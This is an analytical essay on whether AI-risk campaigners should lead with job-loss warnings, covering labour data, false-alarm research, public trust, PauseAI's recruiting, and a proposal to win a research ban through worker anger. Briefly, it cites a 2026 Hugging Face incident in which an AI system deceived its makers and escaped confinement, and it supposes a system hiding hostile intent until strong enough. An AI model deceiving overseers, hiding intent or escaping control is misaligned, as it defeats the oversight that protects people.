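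Amodei's emphasis has shifted since then. In January 2026 he restated the warning in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calling AI a "general labor substitute for humans". By May he was suggesting that if AI automated 90% of a job, people would expand the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026) described this change of tone in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. In June Amodei wrote that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

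In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had not materially raised US unemployment, and he did not expect it to have done so noticeably a year later (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*). In September, Anthropic set out three levels of possible disruption (Jassem 2026, *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*).

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. That period has passed, so the forecast can be checked. Hinton is now among the best-known people warning that AI could end humanity.

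| Forecast | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: AI will outperform radiologists, so stop training them | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | Wrong about the need for radiologists: Outsource Accelerator cites a 10% rise in US employment in the field over a decade |
| Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, January 2025: AI will work as "a sort of mid-level engineer" | "Probably in 2025" | Deadline passed, but the forecast is about ability and too loose to score |
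| Amodei, May 2025: half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone, unemployment at 10–20% | Between May 2026 and May 2030 | Open, and far from fulfilled |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI: customer support jobs "totally gone" | None stated | Has not happened, but cannot fail without a deadline |
| McCrory, July 2026: no noticeable rise in unemployment because of AI | July 2027 | Open, and on course |
| Anthropic, September 2026: one in five white-collar jobs could go | September 2030 | A scenario; too early to compare with events |

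Only Hinton's prediction can be judged with any confidence, and it failed as advice about jobs. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) shows that current models differ widely on which occupations are vulnerable, and suggests that this may be why public opinion is unsettled. A campaigner who names particular occupations therefore runs a greater risk of being wrong than one who predicts disruption in general.

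### The labour market to late 2026

Official unemployment figures do not support Amodei's forecast so far. The rate reached 4.6% in November 2025, a four-year high according to Bloomberg Law's *US Payrolls Rise After October Drop, Unemployment Marches Higher* (2025). It had fallen to 4.1% by October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), and was 4.0% in November.

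The unemployment rate fell to 4% in November only because people left the labour force, as Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. People who have stopped looking for work do not count as unemployed. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The labour force shrank by a million over the year. If all of those people were counted as unemployed, the rate would be about 4.6%, assuming a labour force of roughly 170 million. That is still less than half the lowest figure Amodei gave, and many of them will have retired or left the country.

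Young workers are the main exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. In the other three fifths it grew by about 10%. Had young people's employment in exposed occupations grown as fast as elsewhere, it would stand at 1.10 times its starting level. It actually stands at 0.89 times, and

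0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81,

which is the 19% shortfall that they report. A campaigner could easily turn this into "AI has put 19% of young workers out of a job". That would be wrong in almost every respect. The actual fall was 11%, only in exposed occupations, and employers brought it about mostly by hiring fewer people, with little change in how many left. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

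The shortfall has widened, though by less than the headlines suggest. The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported 13% using a different method. The researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), puts the shortfall at that time at 15% on the current method.

It is uncertain how much of this AI has caused. The gap remains when technology companies are excluded, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with tasks. Rising interest rates are a common alternative explanation, but *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) finds that they poorly explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. However, the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT,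 and national surveys show a smaller gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

Other studies find little effect on employment. Brookings and the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. McCrory found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks people often give to Claude, Anthropic's model, although he noted weaker hiring of young workers.

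Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, looked at 321 occupations and found no detectable effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth where people use AI most. They infer that companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the reverse, that young people's employment changed while base pay hardly did. The studies cover different workers and measure exposure differently, so they could both be right. But a campaigner who says that AI is already cutting both jobs and wages is relying on two studies that each support only half of the claim.

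Call centres should be an easier case, because chatbots answer routine questions. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from October 2026, finds that worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment fell year over year in each of the last eight quarters and in no other quarter since 2009. Other white-collar work kept growing in middle-income countries, so a general slump is unlikely to explain the decline there.

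Yet the Philippines, where outsourcing firms employ about 1.9 million people, added some 60,000 such workers in 2025, according to industry figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Both figures can be correct, since the global decline began in rich countries and the Philippine total includes other kinds of office work. AI may even be moving jobs to the Philippines. Fortune (2026) cites earlier research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%, and the economist Emma Harrington thinks AI could similarly make it easier to hire across language barriers. An industry that has shrunk by about a twentieth is also far from "totally gone", and Sellers (2026) makes the same point about the Philippine industry in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*.

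So the evidence on young workers gives some support to the direction of Amodei's warning, but no evidence supports its scale. For unemployment to reach 10% by May 2030, about ten million more Americans would have to be looking for work. If the young workers' shortfall kept growing at its recent pace of four percentage points in eleven months, it would be about 36% by then, still less than half. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't make this projection, and linear projections are unreliable for a technology that is improving quickly. McCrory concedes that everything could change if AI begins to automate innovation.

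Even the job predictions that seem to be coming true may do little for the forecaster's reputation. A graduate who gets no reply to forty applications cannot tell whether AI is the reason. When jobs are lost because people are never hired, no factory closes and no one gets a dismissal letter, so few people will credit anyone with having predicted it.

### What a wrong forecast costs

Suppose a listener thinks a campaigner is equally likely to have good or poor judgement about AI. Suppose too that bold job forecasts come true 60% of the time for people with good judgement and 20% of the time for people without it. If the forecast comes true, the listener should now think the chance of good judgement is

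(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%.

If the forecast fails, the same calculation gives 33%. The numbers are invented, but any forecast that could raise a campaigner's credibility if it comes true must also be able to lower it if it fails.

How much a failed forecast of job loss should affect belief in catastrophe depends on why it failed. If unemployment stays low because AI stops improving, the danger of a takeover is smaller too. If it stays low because companies are slow to reorganise, or because cheaper services bring in more customers, AI could be as dangerous as ever. McCrory's explanation is between these two: he thinks AI's abilities are uneven, and that complex work still needs people to direct the systems and catch their mistakes. A system that needs this much help is less likely to take over, but the next model could need less.

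A forecast of job loss that comes true is just as ambiguous, because it supports the larger warning only if the lost jobs were difficult ones, such as a lawyer's or an engineer's. Few listeners will sort through these possibilities, and many will count each forecast for or against the doomsayers according to whether it came true.

Hinton's mistake about radiology gives a little evidence of how the public reacts to failed predictions about jobs. It did not stop his warnings about extinction from attracting worldwide attention after he left Google in 2023. But Outsource Accelerator still uses radiology to argue that past fears of automation "consistently proved wrong". Hinton also had a long scientific career behind him, which most campaigners lack, so his case may not apply to them.

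Weather warnings offer far more data, because forecasters issue thousands of them and many are false alarms, including about three quarters of American tornado warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared places where false alarms were more and less common. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people than otherwise expected and injured 14% to 32% more. The likely reason is the "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have sheltered for nothing several times are slower to shelter again.

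Later research complicates that explanation. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people took less protective action in counties with more false alarms. But people's beliefs about the number of false alarms bore little relation to the true number, so they cannot simply have been keeping count. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Dow and Cutter found that hurricane evacuations that turned out to be unnecessary had little influence on whether people on the Carolina coast left the next time; residents seemed to judge each storm for themselves.

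The effect is hard to extend from tornado warnings to AI forecasts. Each tornado warning is about the same danger as the last one and expires within the hour, whereas a job forecast takes years to prove wrong. By then many people have forgotten who made it, although opponents will use recordings to remind them. None of these studies examined what a campaigner would want to know, which is whether a false alarm about one danger makes people ignore a warning about another from the same source. A forecast could also look like a false alarm because people acted on it, as would happen if governments responded to Amodei's by protecting entry-level jobs.

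An experiment in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) suggests that warnings work better when they include a probability. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a forecast and some advice. Frequent false alarms made them follow the advice less and make worse decisions. Slightly lowering the rate of false alarms did not help, but telling participants the probability of freezing did. A campaigner could similarly say "I think there is a 20% chance that unemployment passes 10% by 2030" instead of "AI is coming for your job". This is a weaker slogan, but if unemployment doesn't pass 10%, the campaigner will already have said that this was the more likely outcome.

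Campaigners also have a better record to point to than the one on employment. People who fear loss of control had long predicted that AI systems would deceive their makers and escape confinement, and the Hugging Face incident of summer 2026 was an example of both. Campaigners don't have to argue that the incident is linked to the larger danger, which may be why it did well in Engagious's dial tests.

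### Warnings from people with something to sell

The most quoted job forecasts come from people who sell the technology. Amodei gave Axios his warning after a day on stage promoting what his company's AI could do. Warning workers that they could lose their jobs to AI is close to telling employers that it can do their staff's work, which is what employers want to hear. Amodei told Axios that critics reply, "You're just hyping it up". Quartz described his January 2026 essay as coming from "a podium built out of venture capital".

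The advertising theory doesn't easily explain what happened in 2026. That spring, several AI executives, including Altman and Amodei, began to talk less about unemployment and more about productivity. They did so because their companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to a Business Insider report cited in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), a Chinese news article. If predictions of mass unemployment sold the product, the executives had little reason to tone them down just before a share sale. Amodei returned to the subject in June, and a month later his own head of economics publicly disagreed with him about AI's current effect on jobs, which would be unusual in an advertising campaign.

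But the softening does little for the executives' credibility, because it suggests that what they say about jobs depends partly on whom they are selling to. An alarming forecast may attract customers and a reassuring one may calm investors, so outsiders cannot judge sincerity from what a forecast says. A better test is whether the speaker supports something that would cost them money. Amodei suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue from each use of a model, and acknowledged that it was against his economic interest. This is some evidence of sincerity, though proposing a tax costs him less than paying it would.

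Surveys suggest that the public starts out sceptical. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). University researchers were the group most trusted to develop AI in the public interest, but only about half of respondents had confidence in them. In a Pew survey published in April 2025, about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and about as many doubted that the government could regulate it effectively. These questions are about building and regulating AI, so they are only a rough guide to whose warnings people believe. Someone can distrust a company to develop AI responsibly and still believe it when it admits that AI is dangerous.

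Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a representative American survey from 2023. People who trusted AI companies were less inclined to support restrictions on AI, whether slowdowns or bans, and people who trusted the government were more inclined to. The survey shows only a correlation, so the implications for campaigners are a guess. If trust does affect what people support, a speech about jobs that makes listeners angry with AI companies should help the case for regulation. Adding that politicians have abandoned workers could undo some of the benefit, because it leaves listeners with nobody they trust to regulate AI.

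Campaigners independent of the AI companies can avoid some of the suspicion by not relying on the companies' forecasts. The payroll study is less dramatic than Amodei's interview, but it was written by people who do not sell AI and who list the weaknesses of their evidence.

### When listeners learn the larger worry

Speakers who show concern for workers risk seeming insincere, even if all their forecasts prove accurate. Suppose a warehouse clerk joins a campaign because a speaker seemed worried about warehouse jobs. Six months later she finds an old interview in which the speaker calls unemployment a side issue compared with extinction. She may decide that the speaker only pretended to care about jobs to recruit her, which critics call bait and switch.

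The discovery does more damage than an honest disagreement would, because it changes how she interprets everything else the speaker told her. It also undoes the purpose of talking about jobs, which was to convince her that they shared values. She is likely to find out, because campaigners discuss their strategy in public, as John Sherman did when he described other issues as "side roads" to extinction. Politicians look for such tactics too. Leicht warns in *Political Strategy* that transparent political opportunism can hurt AI policy with both American parties.

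No experiment has yet measured how people recruited over jobs react when they learn that the campaigner is also worried about catastrophic AI risk. Some may not mind, just as many voters accept that a charity that feeds people also hopes to convert them, as long as it does feed them. The reaction probably depends on whether the campaigner did anything for workers in the meantime, and whether they had hidden the larger worry or just had not got to it yet.

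The usual reply is to state both concerns at the start: "I'm worried about what AI will do to your job, and I'm even more worried that we could lose control of it." Nobody can then expose the second concern as a hidden motive, because the speaker has already stated it. The speaker can still follow the advice not to open with extinction by raising it in the second sentence, and this approach avoids Yudkowsky and Soares's charge of dishonesty.

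Openness has a price, because some people who would have stayed for a talk about jobs will leave at the mention of extinction. Let j again be the share that the job message engages, c the share that a message stating both concerns engages, and r the share of the jobs-only audience that leaves on discovering the larger worry. If the people who remain are equally likely to become concerned about extinction in either case, openness reaches more of them when

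c > j × (1 − r), or equivalently r > 1 − c / j.

If the jobs message engages 30% of people and the open one 24%, openness is better if more than a fifth of those engaged by the jobs message would feel deceived and leave. If the open message engages only 15%, more than half would have to leave. The formula understates the harm of concealment because it treats people who leave feeling deceived as if they had never come, when some of them will warn their friends.

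A speaker who does not care about wages is being dishonest if they claim to worry about them as well as extinction. They gain nothing by it and would do better to admit to only one worry. Most people who fear catastrophe presumably do mind if their neighbours lose their livelihoods, but they may not have thought about it for long, and an audience that has will soon ask what they propose to do.

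## Whether worry about work turns into political action

People may believe a speech about AI and jobs and trust the speaker, but still do nothing. The subject may even discourage them from acting. In experiments in Britain and the United States, people who imagined AI destroying more jobs than it creates were less willing to take part in the politics of AI than people who imagined the opposite. A campaign could therefore attract a large audience but make it less willing to act.

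### Imagining a future with fewer jobs

Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) report the experiments in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*. They started with survey answers from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. According to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*, the survey dates from 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, and the average answer was 3.16 on a five-point scale, leaning towards the view that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. That average is above the midpoint by only 4% of the scale's range, though ScienceBlog describes it as well above.

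People who expected AI to replace workers tended to be less satisfied with democracy and less politically active on technology. This remained true after the researchers adjusted for political views, attitudes to technology and social background. But people who already felt let down by politics may also have been more likely to believe that AI would take jobs.

To test which came first, the researchers presented 1,202 people in Britain, and then 1,200 in the United States, with one of two futures, in which AI either eliminated more jobs than it created or created more than it eliminated. In both countries, participants given the future with fewer jobs reported that their trust in democracy had eroded more and that they were less willing to engage politically with future developments in AI. An earlier version of the paper describes an experiment on 400 Americans with the same result.

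ScienceBlog calls the effect "very large", but gives no figure and doesn't specify whether it means the loss of trust or of willingness. By one common convention in psychology, the label means a gap of at least 1.2 standard deviations. The average person who imagined fewer jobs would then score lower than about 88% of those who imagined more. A short description seems unlikely to have changed people's real attachment to democracy by that much. Some participants may have been reporting how they would feel in the future they had imagined.

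The experiments also compared the two futures only with each other, so the gap in willingness to engage could mean that the bleak future discouraged people, that the hopeful one encouraged them, or both. A campaigner normally chooses between a warning about jobs, a warning about something else and silence, so a group that read nothing would have been more useful than one that read about the hopeful future.

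Even so, the result is a serious problem for the strategy of starting with jobs, which needs people to act as well as listen. In the earlier break-even example, a third of the job audience had to become concerned about extinction too. If those people are a fifth less likely to act than people recruited directly, the required share rises to about 42%. If they are less than a third as likely, starting with jobs does worse than direct recruitment even if the whole job audience becomes concerned about extinction. On the other hand, they could be more likely to act, because a warning about extinction might discourage people even more than one about jobs.

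Losing trust in democracy could do separate damage. Listeners who decide that politicians are useless have less reason to ask them for a law, though they might still join a strike.

The researchers did not study why the bleak future had this effect, according to the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*. Granulo suggests telling people that democratic choices can shape AI's effect on work. This is sensible, but the experiments did not test it. They showed that people answer differently when given a different prediction, and a campaigner who believes the bleak prediction cannot honestly replace it with the hopeful one.

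### A warning that came with a promise

Battiston and colleagues did include people who read nothing, and they offered everyone a real petition to sign. Their warning about jobs made people more likely to want politicians to intervene, but it had no significant effect on whether people said they would sign. The optimistic statement lowered willingness to sign by 3 percentage points and the balanced one by 3.5. So people who read the warning were, if anything, more willing to sign than those who read the optimistic statement, which is roughly the opposite of what Granulo and colleagues found.

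The difference may lie in what the warnings contained. In the study by Battiston and colleagues, a fictitious politician gave the warning in a speech and then promised policies to protect workers. Granulo and colleagues described a future in which AI had eliminated the jobs. People may stay willing to act when someone proposes a remedy, and lose heart when nobody does. This is a guess, because the studies differ in other ways too. For example, signing a petition takes a minute, while engaging politically with AI could mean almost anything. Still, campaigners can easily mention a remedy when they describe the threat.

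However, adding the remedy to the warning did not lead more people to offer to help bring about political action, though more of them thought that politicians should act.

About 43% of the sample said they would sign one of three petitions, but only about 3% did. The survey's design probably widened the gap. The polling company would not let the researchers put the link next to the question, so it appeared on the final screen, and people then had to sign publicly on another website. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition and 36% the one about protecting workers, so only about 1% of the sample signed a petition that treated AI mainly as a threat to jobs.

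Two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again. The statements no longer had a detectable effect on what people wanted from government. An American election and the fall of the German government had happened in between, and few political messages read only once would still have an effect after such events. About half of these participants said they had become politically active on AI and automation or would do so, but mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues, which can spread concern but does not reach legislators.

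### Why people keep the problem to themselves

Messages about jobs came first in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, but their focus groups suggest a less encouraging reason why people might respond to the subject. Participants often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain or protect their position. An accountant who hears that AI threatens accounting jobs may well sign up for an evening course rather than take political action.

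Workers can hope to escape job loss by being more adaptable than other workers, and a friend giving career advice will probably recommend that. But retraining can't protect anyone from human extinction, so people who believe in that danger have only collective remedies, if any. This gives them a strong reason either to take part in politics or to despair.

Web searches offer a little more evidence. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs, published three months earlier, had produced no similar rise. The suicide stories involved a dead child, a named company and an obvious question about what the law allowed. People who search for a phrase are not necessarily demanding a law, but the searches suggest that they were looking for a political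 answer.

Campaigners might therefore do better to talk about the country's jobs than about the listener's own. The statements in Battiston and colleagues' experiment changed what people wanted from politicians without making them think their own jobs were in more danger, so concern for society was apparently enough. However, the same paper cites research in which workers watched videos of a language model performing their most frequent task. The videos affected their support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. A threat to someone's own job can evidently influence their politics if they see it happen.

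Unemployment may affect political activity differently from the fear of it. Someone who loses a job gains a grievance and some free time, but also loses income, colleagues and perhaps a union. Unemployed people generally vote less than people with jobs, although some of them voted less before they became unemployed. High unemployment can still increase political activity overall by making people who still have jobs afraid of losing them. Even if unemployment reached 10%, nine workers in ten would have jobs, so an increase in their activity could outweigh a drop among the unemployed.

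People who are angry about losing work might not blame AI. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, note that foreign trade provoked a strong backlash and helped populist parties grow. Earlier waves of automation caused less political conflict, partly because those parties blamed the resulting job losses on trade, offshoring and migration.

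Borwein and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023 and sorted them by what they expected AI to do to companies, customers and workers. The largest group, 37.5%, expected AI to replace workers' skills, lower wages and make products worse. Another 33.5% expected it to make workers better at their jobs. The first group was more likely than the second to favour taxing and regulating AI, but also more likely to favour cutting immigration, especially of low-skilled workers.

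Each person could choose at most three of ten policies, so someone who chose a cut in immigration had one fewer choice left for AI. The survey does not show that fear of AI caused either preference. But politicians who want to restrict immigration already have an audience among people who expect AI to take jobs, and these politicians could use a campaigner's warnings for their own ends. The same expectation about AI can evidently go with different politics. In the United States, people in the first group were more likely than those in the second to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020, while in Canada they were more likely to have voted for the left-wing New Democrats.

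### What PauseAI's organisers have found

PauseAI campaigns for a global halt to the development of the most advanced AI. Its organisers have tried recruiting people through their work and disagree about whether to continue.

In a comment on Soares's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (June 2025), one organiser described having thought that anyone who supported a pause, for whatever reason, would eventually come to worry about extinction. The organiser had reasoned that people who become vegan to protect the environment often come to care about animals as well, and that AI might be similar. After thinking it over for about a year at PauseAI, the organiser concluded that this expectation was wrong.

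Recruitment had been harder than expected. The administrators of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. Several media campaigns about copyright attracted little attention. The organiser did not know why, but thought that even a successful campaign of this kind would have taken the movement in the wrong direction, and that PauseAI should instead emphasise extinction in everything it did. When its members protested against Google DeepMind for breaking safety commitments, for example, their signs, speeches and comic sketch all mentioned extinction.

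This account is useful because the organiser had believed in the strategy, tried it and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failure. Getting no response from 80,000 people is also a poor result. Even if only 2% of the members had seen the posts and 1% of those had got in touch, PauseAI would have gained 16 people.

But this was one unusual group, whose members were angry about existing programs that companies had trained on artists' work. The pause PauseAI wanted on more advanced systems would leave those programs running, so it would not address the artists' complaint. The organiser also had no comparison, and a post about extinction might have done just as badly in the same group. Some people do join because of their work. PauseAI US, a separate organisation, describes its community as including artists who fear losing their jobs and members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

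In 2026, PauseAI began a campaign that opens with job loss. Its page, *AI is not just coming for your job*, first tells readers that AI companies want to automate every job, including theirs. It then describes AI systems that decide who gets a loan or a diagnosis, followed by systems more capable than people in every field, whose builders do not know how to control them. The page mentions human extinction before it calls for a pause and suggests steps such as joining a local group or writing to an elected official, which takes two minutes.

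This is closer to stating both worries openly than to hiding one behind the other, and it gives people something to do besides retrain. It also partly answers the organiser's objection, because the full page makes clear that the campaign is not only about wages. The page says that it is not a campaign "to save any one job", which may put off readers who came to save a particular job.

*One year of PauseAI UK*, a review by the British branch, likewise calls job automation "a good stepping stone" towards confronting extinction. The movement it describes is small. About 20 volunteers give more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 take part fairly reliably when asked. In February 2026, about 300 people marched past technology companies' offices in London, whereas a year earlier the branch's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50. About half of the marchers came with Pull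 the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms. That group put the turnout at 500.

That growth does not show that worry about jobs leads to worry about extinction, because PauseAI UK's attendance figures do not record why people came or whether their concerns later changed. The group presents itself as concerned with future AI and expects people who already have that worry to find it. It thinks that progress in AI will increase its numbers more than persuasion will. PauseAI's international organisation counts more than 2,000 members on its Discord chat server and more than 100 volunteers, but these counts do not separate people by what brought them in either. They do suggest that only a small share of those who join a conversation go on to do much.

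PauseAI could find out more by randomly showing visitors to its website either a page that opens with jobs or one that opens with extinction. If 3% of visitors joined from one page and 4% from the other, each page would need about 5,300 visitors for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because this would measure only attention, the organisers would also have to contact the recruits some months later, ask what worried them most and count what they had done.

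### Using workers' anger to win a ban

Sterri and Skjelbred's plan to win a ban on frontier AI research through a workers' revolt is much more ambitious than recruiting volunteers.

Sterri and Skjelbred's argument began as a reply to three other philosophers, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who had argued that preventing small AI accidents might increase the danger, because accidents could frighten the world into a ban. Campaigners might therefore do better to let accidents happen and make political use of them. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to expose people to serious harm for such an uncertain benefit. They also think accidents are unreliable. A company can call a small one a glitch it has fixed, while a very large one may come too late. A system that intends to turn on people might behave perfectly until it is strong enough to succeed, so there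 would be no warning accident.

They think job losses are more dependable, because AI is likely to cause them and nobody can dismiss them as a glitch. In their account, rapid automation puts many people out of work before they can retrain. Workers become angry and radical, as the Luddites did when textile machines threatened their trades. Unions direct that anger at AI, with support from small businesses and employers' organisations that also face ruin. Workers in many countries suffer the same losses or see them coming, so the unions coordinate across borders and demand a ban that governments sign and enforce.

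The plan depends on automation happening quickly, because gradual automation would give new industries time to absorb some of the people who lose their jobs. It would also divide workers, since people who blame themselves for not learning the right skills stop seeing themselves as victims of a shared disaster.

So far, the change has mainly been weaker hiring of young people, which looks much more like gradual displacement, and people in the focus groups already saw retraining as their own responsibility. The evidence so far therefore supports Sterri and Skjelbred's explanation of why gradual displacement prevents a revolt more than their hope that there will be one.

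They conclude from the need for speed that campaigners might, for now, support faster automation and oppose labour protections, taxes on AI use and a universal basic income. They accept that too much automation could bring chaos or authoritarian rule, but note that businesses have been slow to adopt AI, so they think automation could be sped up for some time before either becomes likely.

This overestimates what campaigners can do. Companies decide how fast to automate, mostly based on cost and what the technology can do. A movement whose British branch has about 20 regular organisers would hardly change that pace, but it could seriously damage its reputation by trying.

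Sterri and Skjelbred also say that the expectation of widespread automation could mobilise people before it happens, without a sudden shock. The experiments by Granulo and colleagues bear most directly on this part of their argument, and in them expecting job losses went with less willingness to engage than expecting new jobs. The experiments are weaker evidence against the claim that actual mass unemployment could mobilise people. How comfortable people respond after imagining a bad future for a few minutes is a poor guide to what a million people would do in the month after losing their jobs.

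One objection they consider is that it is wrong to let workers suffer for the sake of a ban that might never come. They reply that society generally permits automation even when it hurts people, because it benefits almost everyone in the long run, and that letting companies automate is less objectionable than letting accidents happen. This reply does not fit their plan well, because the ban is supposed to stop AI before it can replace most workers, which would also cut off much of the long-run benefit that is meant to justify the harm. They could answer that survival is a greater benefit than growth, but defenders of the accident strategy could say the same. Also, a campaigner who opposes unemployment support to make people angrier is doing more than permitting automation.

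Another objection is that mass unemployment could make catastrophe more likely, and Sterri and Skjelbred describe several ways this might happen. Skilled, unemployed people with a grievance might use AI to commit atrocities. Voters might turn to authoritarian leaders, who would be less likely to cooperate on an international ban. Instability within and between countries could also raise the risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

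They reply that slowing automation down would be no safer. They doubt that anyone could build a coalition against AI before workers faced a clear threat. If governments banned companies from deploying AI, investors could keep funding research while working to overturn the ban. Once the ban ended, companies would release far more capable systems all at once, with little experience of how those systems behaved, and unemployment would rise more sharply than under gradual automation.

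That is a good argument against banning AI products while allowing research to continue. It is not a reason to speed up automation, because campaigners could support help for workers while also asking for a ban on dangerous research. It also does not address the danger of an authoritarian backlash. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that a sudden release could cause extreme social unrest, yet their own plan requires a sudden shock. Borwein and colleagues found a preference for immigration cuts, which suggests that others would compete with unions to direct the anger.

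Campaigners would also lose credibility under the plan, since workers have little reason to follow people who did nothing to protect their jobs. To solve this, Sterri and Skjelbred propose that some members of the AI safety community speed up automation while others build alliances with workers. They leave open whether anyone could keep this secret, but it seems very unlikely. The two groups would share friends, donors and employers, and a single leaked message would discredit everyone involved, including alliance builders who sincerely wanted to help workers.

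Finally, the revolt might come too late. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will insist on returns from each generation of AI. This is not decisive, because investors also pay for profits they expect in the future, and a company can earn a great deal from AI that helps employees without replacing them. The Hugging Face incident came well before any sign of a workers' uprising, though it does not settle which danger will arrive first.

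Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that a ban won by a workers' revolt might also stop AI safety research, because people could see it as a step towards the systems that would replace them. They hope labour movements would learn to distinguish safety research from research that builds those systems. Campaigners would have a much better chance of teaching these movements the difference if they had already spent years working with them honestly.

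The most useful part of the proposal does not require anyone to speed up automation. If large job losses come quickly, politicians will look for something to offer angry voters, and they are likely to choose from demands that already exist. Campaigners could have a demand for a ban on dangerous research ready by then, and could support unemployment pay and retraining in the meantime. That support would make some workers less angry, but would give them more reason to listen to the campaigners.

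## Alliances with workers, unions and parties

Workers whom campaigners win over often already belong to a union, and many regularly vote for the same party. Unlike most people worried about catastrophic AI risk, unions and parties know how to put pressure on a legislature. An alliance with them could give a small cause enough power to change the law, but they have their own aims, which could displace the concern about catastrophe.

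### The case for a broad coalition

Alex McCoy, who works on alliances with the left for Humans First, expects Congress to legislate on AI whether or not people who fear extinction take part. He told Transformer that the organised groups that do take part will shape the laws. He thinks people with good arguments will never overcome the industry's money and influence unless they ally with groups that also have power.

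Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on American elections) backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million by spring 2026 and claimed to have raised $140 million. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people, with signs such as "IT'S SMART ENOUGH". An AI-generated picture of the event showed a dense crowd and a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS". McCoy wants real protests to look more like the picture. He wants to organise around the people AI already affects most, because he expects them to fight the hardest.

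The publication Transformer uses an imaginary family in Ohio to illustrate how many people are worried about AI. The father dislikes his employer's new AI policies, and a company is building a data centre behind the local school. The parents don't know what their teenager does on ChatGPT, and their older daughter wants to leave college to work in construction. John Sherman told Transformer that campaigners who want a real movement need to "run full speed ahead" towards people with worries like these.

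Akshyae Singh co-founded The Frame, a programme for people who make videos about AI safety. He says people outside Washington and Silicon Valley usually react to the AI safety community by asking, "Who are you guys?" He also complains that the community's members rarely try anything without firm proof that it will work. Nobody can have such proof for a kind of coalition that has never existed, whether or not it is a good idea.

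McCoy is probably right that organised groups shape laws, but a union with enough influence to get a testing requirement into a bill could also trade it away for something its members want more.

### Leicht's case against a movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht argued that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good. Movements form around specific demands, and members may see a change of demand as betrayal. But nobody knows which AI laws will prove useful, and the answer changes with the technology. A movement that had demanded a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now be stuck with an unworkable policy. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union did well because one demand united people with very different motives, but those people did not then move together to another issue. The demands safety advocates were making in 2025, such as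 transparency and protection for whistleblowers, were too modest to rally anyone.

Leicht also thinks a movement could not tell whether it was succeeding, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, can count deaths, and if seat belts are not enough they can turn to car design or speed limits without seeming to abandon the cause. Some apparent victories in AI might even make things worse, as when a company stops releasing its most advanced models but keeps using them internally.

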